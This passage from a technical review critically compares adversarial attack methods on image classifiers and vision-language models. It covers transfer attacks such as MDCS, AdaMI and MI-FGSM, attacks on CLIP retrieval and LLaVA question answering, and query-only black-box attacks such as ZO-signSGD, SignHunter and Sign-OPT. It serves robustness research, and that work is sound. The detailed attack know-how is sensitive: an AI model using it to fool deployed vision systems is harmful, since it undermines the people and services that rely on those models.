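Tao and colleagues (2026) used a grid search to choose $\gamma$, the factor of 2 to 4 by which MDCS lengthens the usual step size. In their test from ResNet-50 to Inception v3, the transfer rate of MDCS-MI rose as $\gamma$ increased from 0.25 and levelled off at about 47% once $\gamma$ passed 2, so the result depends a good deal on the step size. They report a lower rate of 41.3% for the same two networks in their main comparison and do not explain the difference.

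The search also used one of the network pairs in the final comparison, which gives MDCS a further advantage over a baseline with default settings, even if a small one.

The two AdaGrad-type attacks show how much step size can matter. In the 2023 study, AdaI-FGM, which takes very long first steps, raised the Inception v3 to Inception v4 transfer rate by 24.5 points, from 21.2% to 45.7%. The 2025 study used essentially the same AdaGrad rule with a step size of $\varepsilon/10$ and gained only 0.8 points over I-FGSM on Inception v3. The networks and budgets differ, but the much smaller gain suggests that most of the earlier improvement came from longer steps.

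The smaller gain is more informative because longer steps cannot explain it. With that step size, no AdaGrad step can be longer than an I-FGSM step, yet AdaGrad still transferred slightly better. Its memory of past gradients may have helped, or the gain may have come from giving more weight to the early steps, which a signed attack could also do.

A result for HBI-FGSM in the 2023 study supports the same conclusion. This attack takes signed steps and adds 7% of the previous movement. If the signed part has a fixed length, this momentum can lengthen a step by at most 8%. Yet HBI-FGSM reached a 32.3% success rate from Inception v3 to Inception v4, 11.1 points more than I-FGSM. The most likely reason is that it also used a longer signed step.

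AdaMI has a related problem, because the search for its memory parameter $\beta$ also tuned its step size. Tao and colleagues (2025) themselves say that MI-FGSM may beat AdaMI in short runs because it takes larger steps.

### Image quality

An attack could also transfer better by changing the image more within the same max-norm budget. Tao and colleagues (2025) measured the change with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features an Inception network extracts from two sets of images. A lower FID means the altered images are more like the originals. The FID was 11.7 for I-FGSM, 13.5 for AdaGrad, 30.3 for MI-FGSM and 34.6 for AdaMI. Momentum therefore came with much more distortion, and AdaMI distorted the images more than MI-FGSM did, although Tao and colleagues claim that AdaMI maintains imperceptibility. The version of AdaMI that averages squared gradients instead of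 squared momentum had an even higher FID, 37.3, and did slightly worse than AdaMI on Inception v3.

The same study also put AdaMI's multipliers into six other momentum attacks. The table shows how this changed each attack's average transfer rate over seven targets (some different from those above) and its FID.

| Attack modified | Change in average transfer (points) | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|
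| MI-FGSM | +2.1 | +4.3 |
| NCS | +2.0 | +2.8 |
| NI-FGSM | +1.8 | +3.7 |
| EMI-FGSM | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| PGN | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| VMI-FGSM | +0.4 | +1.4 |
| IE-FGSM | +0.3 | +0.3 |

The three attacks that gained the most in transfer also had the largest increases in FID. Larger or more visible perturbations could explain those gains. The other four each gained less than a point, about what one would expect from small differences in tuning.

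However, FID is computed from the features of an Inception network, so an example that transfers well to Inception v3 may raise FID even if people would see no difference. The Euclidean length of the perturbation would be a better control, along with a measure that does not depend on a network similar to the targets.

Tao and colleagues (2026) used seven measures of image quality to choose $\gamma$ for MDCS, and they write that increasing $\gamma$ improves all of them except FID and the max norm. This is puzzling because they also say they chose $\gamma$ to balance transfer against imperceptibility, and there would be little to balance if one value improved both. For AdaMSI-FGM, the only evidence on image quality is a set of example pictures.

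### Vision-language models

The adaptive attacks have also been tried on models that handle both images and text. Tao and colleagues (2026) attacked retrieval, where a model finds the text that matches an image or the image that matches a text. They added MDCS to three existing attacks, using a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255. SA-AET was the strongest of the three. When they used it to build examples on a convolutional version of CLIP, MDCS raised the success rate for finding text against another model, TCL, from 25.2% to 33.4%. When they built the examples on a transformer version of CLIP and tested them on the model ALBEF, the rate rose from 36.0% to 42.3%. Between ALBEF and TCL, where SA-AET already succeeded more than 96% of the time, the gain was 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points.

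These gains are larger than most of those on image classifiers. But the original attacks use signed steps of the PGD type, and if the MDCS versions also added momentum, as MDCS-MI does, some of the improvement comes from momentum. The rest of the attack's design matters more than the optimiser. In the test from convolutional CLIP to TCL, a plain PGD attack succeeded 4.5% of the time, so the design of SA-AET added about 21 points and MDCS about 8.

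Both groups of adaptive attacks were also tested in a white-box setting on visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about a picture. The two papers report identical accuracies for the PGD attack and MI-FGSM, so their results can go in one table. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. "With text" means the prompt also included the text that software had read from the image.

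| Model and prompt | No attack | PGD attack | MI-FGSM | MDCS-MI | AdaMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, question only | 47.3% | 22.1% | 20.9% | 20.9% | 18.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, with text | 58.5% | 37.5% | 37.2% | 35.4% | 33.4% |
| PrismVLM, question only | 56.9% | 26.1% | 26.0% | 22.8% | 21.5% |
| PrismVLM, with text | 61.9% | 31.4% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 24.5% |

Here the order of the gains is reversed. Momentum made almost no difference, whereas AdaMI lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 7.1 points more than MI-FGSM. This makes sense if momentum mainly reduces overfitting to the surrogate and adaptive steps mainly help raise the loss, because overfitting doesn't harm the attack when the surrogate is also the target. Longer steps could also raise the loss, so this test has the same weakness as the transfer tests.

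### What a matched comparison would hold fixed

A fair test of adaptive multipliers would compare attacks with and without them, using the same surrogate, images, perturbation budget and number of gradient computations. It would also match the total distance the steps can move a pixel value, and report the size of the final perturbation. Both attacks would get the same amount of tuning, on target networks not used for the final results.

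The 2024 tests by Zhang and colleagues come closest, although they vary the step size over time and not separately for each pixel value. They compared equal steps with four decaying schedules, using 10,000 images, a budget of 16/255 and ten signed steps. The step sizes in every schedule add up to the budget, so a pixel value whose gradient keeps its sign changes by the same total amount under each one.

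| Schedule | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 36.1% | 55.6% |
| Logarithmic | 35.9% | 56.9% |
| Linear | 35.7% | 56.4% |
| Exponential | 37.8% | 59.9% |
| Power law | 38.4% | 57.7% |

Decaying steps changed I-FGSM's transfer rate by between −0.4 and +2.3 points. In the earlier tests on ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found gains of 2.7 to 3.0 points, which still left I-FGSM behind a single FGSM step. The lack of decay can therefore account for only a small part of the fall in I-FGSM's transfer rate.

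MI-FGSM gained more, up to 4.3 points with the exponential schedule, which uses 63% of the budget on the first step. MDCS added 1.6 points to MI-FGSM's average when VGG-16 was the surrogate. The target networks were different, so the comparison does not prove that the schedule is better, but signed steps can match gains of that size without separate multipliers. But the exponential schedule lowered the transfer rate of another attack, PI-FGSM, from 60.2% to 52.1%, so it is not a safe default.

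Tuning also shrinks the benefit of momentum. With the usual settings, MI-FGSM beat I-FGSM by 19.5 points. With the best settings that Zhang and colleagues (2024) found for each, MI-FGSM reached 56.7% and I-FGSM 51.6%, a difference of 5.1 points. Much of momentum's apparent advantage therefore comes from comparing it with I-FGSM at ten steps, which suits I-FGSM badly. In a small test with 100 examples against Google's commercial image-recognition service, adjusting the settings of five attacks added 11.6 points to their average success rate of 23.6%, more than any adaptive attack gained over MI-FGSM in the tests above.

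Running MI-FGSM with MDCS's longer steps would provide some of the missing evidence on adaptive multipliers. Another experiment that needs little compute would be to shuffle the multipliers among the pixel values at each step, as Balles and colleagues did with Adam's damping factors in training. If the shuffled attack transferred equally well, the gain would come from the step lengths and not from which pixel values take the longer steps.

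## Attacks that must estimate the gradient from queries

An attacker who can only submit images and read the network's outputs has no gradient to take the sign of, but can estimate one from changes in the loss. The usual method moves the image a short distance $\eta$ in a random direction $u$ of length 1 and computes

$$\hat g = d\; \frac{J(x + \eta u) - J(x)}{\eta}\; u .$$

For small $\eta$, the fraction is approximately the slope of the loss along $u$, which is $g^\top u$. Multiplying by $d$ makes the average estimate almost equal to the gradient. But a single estimate is nearly all noise, because it lies along $u$ whatever the gradient is. Its root-mean-square length is $\sqrt d$ times the gradient's length, or 518 times for the 268,203 values of an Inception v3 image. Averaging over $q$ directions divides the variance by $q$ and takes $q + 1$ queries. With ten directions, the cosine between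 the estimate and the gradient is only about 0.006.

Unlike a white-box attacker, a query attacker therefore works with random gradient estimates, like mini-batch gradients in training, and this randomness is a reason to use past estimates as well.

### How noise flips a sign

The table shows the effect on weak coordinates, using estimates of the earlier gradient $g = (3, 1, -1, 0.5)$ from four directions and assuming a linear loss.

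| Direction | Slope | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (½, ½, ½, −½) | 1.25 | (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, −2.5) |
| (½, ½, −½, ½) | 2.75 | (5.5, 5.5, −5.5, 5.5) |
| (½, −½, ½, ½) | 0.75 | (1.5, −1.5, 1.5, 1.5) |
| (½, −½, −½, −½) | 1.25 | (2.5, −2.5, −2.5, −2.5) |
| Average | | (3, 1, −1, 0.5) |

The first coordinate has the right sign in all four estimates, while each of the others has the wrong sign in two. The average is exact because the four directions are perpendicular, which random directions rarely are. The attack has to average the estimates before taking the sign, because a majority vote among the four signs would be tied for every coordinate except the first.

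With one random direction, the probability that coordinate $i$ gets the right sign is

$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arcsin\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_2} ,$$

which is 85% for the first coordinate and 55% for the last. Averaging over 100 random directions raises the last figure to about 97%.

In a real image, almost every coordinate of the gradient is small compared with the noise in its estimate. With $q$ directions, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of about $\|g\|_2/\sqrt q$, whereas a typical coordinate has a magnitude of about $\|g\|_2/\sqrt d$. With ten directions and 268,203 pixel values, the estimated sign of a typical coordinate is right about 50.2% of the time. Reaching 84% would take about $d$ directions, but with $d + 1$ queries the attacker could instead measure every coordinate separately.

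Noise this strong also makes the average signed step roughly proportional to the gradient, with coordinate $i$ moving by about $0.8\,\alpha\sqrt q\, g_i/\|g\|_2$. Over many steps, the random errors largely cancel and the image drifts along the raw gradient. In a theorem consistent with this, Safaryan and Richtárik measure the progress of signed descent under symmetric, single-peaked noise by a quantity that behaves like the L1 norm of the gradient when noise is weak and like its squared L2 norm when noise is strong.

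Momentum reduces the noise without extra queries. A running average with a decay rate of 0.9 has about the same variance as a plain average of 19 estimates. If the gradient barely changes over those steps, taking the sign of the running average instead of a single estimate makes the step's expected gain about 4.4 times larger.

### ZO-signSGD and ZO-AdaMM

Zeroth-order (ZO) methods use only loss values. *signSGD via Zeroth-Order Oracle* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced ZO-signSGD, which takes the sign of each coordinate of the gradient estimate $\hat g$ and moves every coordinate by the same amount. *ZO-AdaMM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses $\hat g$ in AMSGrad, the version of Adam whose divisor uses the running maximum of the average squared gradient. This method reduces to ZO-signSGD when both decay rates are zero and the running maximum is removed, and to a raw gradient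 step when there is no momentum and the divisor is fixed at 1.

For one image, no constraint and $T$ steps, the guarantees are, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla J\|_2 \lesssim \frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt T} + \frac{d}{\sqrt q} \;\;\text{(ZO-signSGD)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|\nabla J\|_2^2 \lesssim \frac{d}{\sqrt T} + \frac{d^2}{T} \;\;\text{(ZO-AdaMM)} .$$

The term $d/\sqrt q$ does not shrink as the attack continues, so the theorem for ZO-signSGD guarantees only a neighbourhood of a stationary point. The attacker would have to use more directions per step in longer runs to reach the point itself. ZO-AdaMM's bound has no such constant term, though it depends more heavily on $d$ than the bound for raw steps.

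Neither bound is very informative about a real attack. With ten directions and an ImageNet image, the floor for ZO-signSGD is tens of thousands of times larger than the largest gradient that the theorem allows. The floor is also pessimistic because it covers skewed noise like that in the earlier counterexamples, where most signs are wrong. But if the loss is linear over the distance $\eta$, a random direction gives the right sign more than half the time, by the arcsine formula.

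ZO-AdaMM's theoretical advantage also disappears under constraints. For constrained non-convex problems, such as an attack with a max-norm budget, Chen and colleagues prove convergence only without momentum, and only to a neighbourhood whose size depends on the variance of the gradient estimates.

Chen and colleagues also warn that Adam-type methods can fail if they use ordinary projection instead of weighted projection. Their example minimises $-2x_1 - x_2$ under an L1 constraint. From $(0.5, 0.5)$, a signed step increases both coordinates equally, and ordinary projection undoes it, although $(1, 0)$ is better. (The printed constraint, $|x_1 + x_2| \le 1$, should be $|x_1| + |x_2| \le 1$, since the printed problem has no minimum.) They suggest that this failure may explain the weak results of ZO-NES, a signed attack with ordinary projection. But their attacks are constrained only by the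 valid pixel range, which is a box, and the two projections are identical in a box.

### What Adam's memory adds

In training, Adam's damping shortens the steps for weights with noisy gradients. Random-direction estimates, however, have almost the same noise in every coordinate unless a few coordinates dominate the gradient. The average of the squared estimates over many steps is therefore nearly the same for all pixel values, and dividing by its square root changes the step's length but hardly its direction. When ZO-AdaMM averages over many steps, its update is thus close to a raw gradient step with momentum.

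Chen and colleagues found that $\beta_2$ between 0.3 and 0.5 worked best, well below the usual values above 0.9. They interpret this as evidence that it is better to normalise by the current estimate, as a signed step does. However, the running maximum never decreases, and after hundreds of steps every pixel value is likely to have had a large estimate. A lower $\beta_2$ lets single large estimates raise the maximum further, which shortens later steps. The search for $\beta_2$ may therefore have tuned the step size as well as the weight given to past estimates.

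In the main comparison, the attacks targeted Inception v3 on 100 ImageNet images, with 1,000 steps and ten directions per step. They minimised a weighted sum of the squared L2 length of the perturbation and an attack loss that is zero once the model misclassifies the image. The attacks in the first three rows of the table keep pixel values valid through a change of variables, and those in the last three use projection.

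| Method | Type of step | Success rate | Steps to first success | Squared L2 length at first success | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-SGD | Raw | 78% | 159 | 38.4 | 37.9 |
| ZO-signSGD | Signed | 74% | 179 | 23.0 | 28.5 |
| ZO-AdaMM | Adaptive | 81% | 173 | 28.6 | 28.2 |
| ZO-PSGD | Raw | 78% | 112 | 60.3 | 58.1 |
| ZO-NES | Signed | 82% | 229 | 82.8 | 84.4 |
| ZO-AdaMM | Adaptive | 78% | 197 | 23.8 | 23.7 |

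Every method used the same number of queries per step, about 11, so ZO-AdaMM needed roughly 1,900 to 2,200 queries for its first success. Its success rates were not clearly better than those of the signed methods, since a difference of a few images in 100 could easily be due to chance. With projection, though, its perturbations were much smaller.

The signed methods also failed to converge. After its first success, an attack can concentrate on shrinking the perturbation, but ZO-signSGD's perturbation grew from 23.0 to 28.5. A signed step moves each pixel value by the full step length even when the gradient estimate is almost all noise. If an attacker had kept the first successful image, ZO-signSGD would have given a smaller perturbation than ZO-AdaMM, at least on the images where each method succeeded.

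ZO-AdaMM did better in a longer test, in which a single perturbation had to fool the network on 100 images. After 40,000 steps, its perturbation fooled the network on 84% of the images and had a squared length of 38.4, compared with 74% and 67.7 for ZO-NES.

These tests don't show that the adaptive divisor was responsible. ZO-AdaMM used momentum with $\beta_1 = 0.9$, while the baselines, as Chen and colleagues describe them, had none. The obvious control would be a signed attack with the same momentum. The objective also penalised L2 length, for which the signed step is not the best direction, so the ranking might differ under a max-norm budget. A survey, *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025), repeats that ZO-AdaMM converges faster than the raw and signed methods, but in the table above raw steps reached their first success sooner.

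In an earlier test, Liu and colleagues got better results by using the sign of the estimated gradient. They attacked one image from each class of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over the ten images from each dataset.

| Method | MNIST: steps to first success | MNIST: L2 length | CIFAR-10: steps to first success | CIFAR-10: L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-SGD | 184 | 2.345 | 302 | 0.177 |
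| ZO-signSGD | 103 | 2.381 | 250 | 0.208 |
| Vote among signs | 151 | 2.418 | 389 | 0.219 |
| ZO-NES | 227 | 2.488 | 363 | 0.235 |

ZO-signSGD was faster than raw steps but produced slightly larger perturbations. All the methods had the same learning rate, which gives signed and raw steps different lengths, so the difference in speed may come from step size. Comparing ZO-signSGD with the vote avoids this problem, because both take signed steps of equal length. On both datasets, averaging the estimates before taking the sign worked better than voting, as in the four-coordinate example.

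Liu and colleagues argue that taking the sign helps because it limits the effect of extremely noisy coordinates. They demonstrate this with a toy problem in which one coordinate has enormous noise and the others have none. Random-direction estimates spread their noise almost evenly across coordinates, so this benefit should be small in an attack.

### Searching for the signs directly

Another argument for using signs in query attacks is that a sign contains less information than a magnitude. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, imagine an attacker who guesses all $d$ signs and learns how many are wrong. Each reply has $d + 1$ possible values, so it carries at most $\log_2(d+1)$ bits, and finding all $d$ signs takes at least $d/\log_2(d+1)$ guesses. For an Inception v3 image, this lower bound is about 15,000 guesses, whereas measuring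 the whole gradient one coordinate at a time takes 268,204 queries.

A real attacker can observe the loss but not the number of wrong signs. On a linear loss, the two are equivalent only if all the gradient's coordinates have the same magnitude. When Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tried to estimate the number of wrong signs from the loss, search methods designed for exact counts failed.

The SignHunter attack needs only comparisons between losses. It starts with any list of signs, one per pixel value, and moves each value by the full budget in the direction of its sign. It then tries flipping all the signs, then each half of the list, then each quarter, and so on down to single signs, keeping a flip only if the loss does not fall. With the gradient $(3, 1, -1, 0.5)$, a budget of 0.1 and all signs positive at first, the search runs as follows.

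| Query | Signs tested | Gain in loss | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + + + + | 0.35 | Start |
| 2 | − − − − | −0.35 | No |
| 3 | − − + + | −0.45 | No |
| 4 | + + − − | 0.45 | Yes |
| 5 | − + − − | −0.15 | No |
| 6 | + − − − | 0.25 | No |
| 7 | + + + − | 0.25 | No |
| 8 | + + − + | 0.55 | Yes |

The last row is the FGSM perturbation. On any linear loss, the full search finds all the signs and matches FGSM, but it takes at least about $2d$ queries, more than measuring the gradient directly would take. Its advantage is that it tries large blocks first, so it reaches 82% of the possible gain by the fourth query.

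An attack can succeed even if many of its gradient signs are wrong. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly gave FGSM the right signs for the 30% of coordinates with the largest gradients and random signs for the rest, and it still fooled networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet about 70% of the time. If the gradient's coordinates follow a normal distribution, that 30% accounts for 58% of the L1 norm, so the attack would keep 58% of FGSM's expected gain on a linear loss.

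SignHunter fooled an ordinary MNIST network on every test image, using 12 queries on average, with a max-norm budget of 0.3 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Across three datasets and two kinds of budget, its failure rate was 3.8 times lower than that of ZO-signSGD, NES and Bandits (an attack that reuses information from earlier queries) combined. The comparison may favour SignHunter because Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tuned the other attacks on an artificial concave loss, while SignHunter has no settings to tune. On the robust CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues' public challenge, SignHunter reduced accuracy to 47.16% with 5,000 queries per image, compared with 45.71% for a white-box PGD attack with 20 steps and ten restarts.

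Much of this success probably comes from testing corners of the box. After 1,000 queries on an ImageNet image, SignHunter has only flipped blocks of about 500 values or more, so it cannot have found the gradient's sign at each pixel. Yet 1,000 queries were enough to raise the error rate of one adversarially trained ImageNet network from 26.7% to 90.8%. SignHunter was less effective with L2 budgets, where changing every value equally is no longer the best use of the budget. On ImageNet with an L2 budget, Bandits needed fewer queries than SignHunter to reach any success rate above about 35%.

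### The sign of a directional derivative

Some attackers see only the predicted label, so they have no loss values to compare. The Sign-OPT attack (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) searches for the direction $\theta$ in which the label changes closest to the original image. Let $r(\theta)$ be the distance to that change. Measuring $r$ requires a binary search with tens of queries, but one query shows whether a small change of direction $\eta u$ raises or lowers it. The attacker submits the image at distance $r(\theta)$ from the original in the direction $\theta + \eta u$. If the label is still correct, the boundary is further away in that direction, and the sign of the change in $r$ is +1. Otherwise the sign is −1.

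Sign-OPT multiplies each random direction by its sign and averages the results:

$$\hat g = \frac1Q \sum_{k=1}^{Q} \mathrm{sign}\big(r(\theta + \eta u_k) - r(\theta)\big)\, u_k .$$

Sign-OPT takes the sign of one number, the slope along $u_k$, and leaves the relative sizes of the coordinates of $u_k$ unchanged, whereas ZO-signSGD takes the sign of each coordinate separately. If the entries of $u_k$ are independent and normally distributed, the average approaches $0.8\,\nabla r/\|\nabla r\|_2$ as $Q$ grows. Sign-OPT therefore estimates the direction of the raw gradient, so the identity that links signed steps to Adam does not apply to it.

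Cheng and colleagues used 200 directions per step and compared Sign-OPT with an earlier attack that had the same objective and measured $r$ by binary search. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, after 30,000 queries, Sign-OPT had found perturbations with an L2 length below 3 for 50% of images, compared with 14% for the earlier attack. After 160,000 queries, the figures were 90% and 34%.

Most of that saving comes from replacing a binary search with a single query, which also helps other methods. When Cheng and colleagues used the same single-query test in ZO-signSGD, it needed far fewer queries than before, but Sign-OPT still converged faster. They attribute the remaining difference to the magnitudes in $u_k$, which ZO-signSGD discards.
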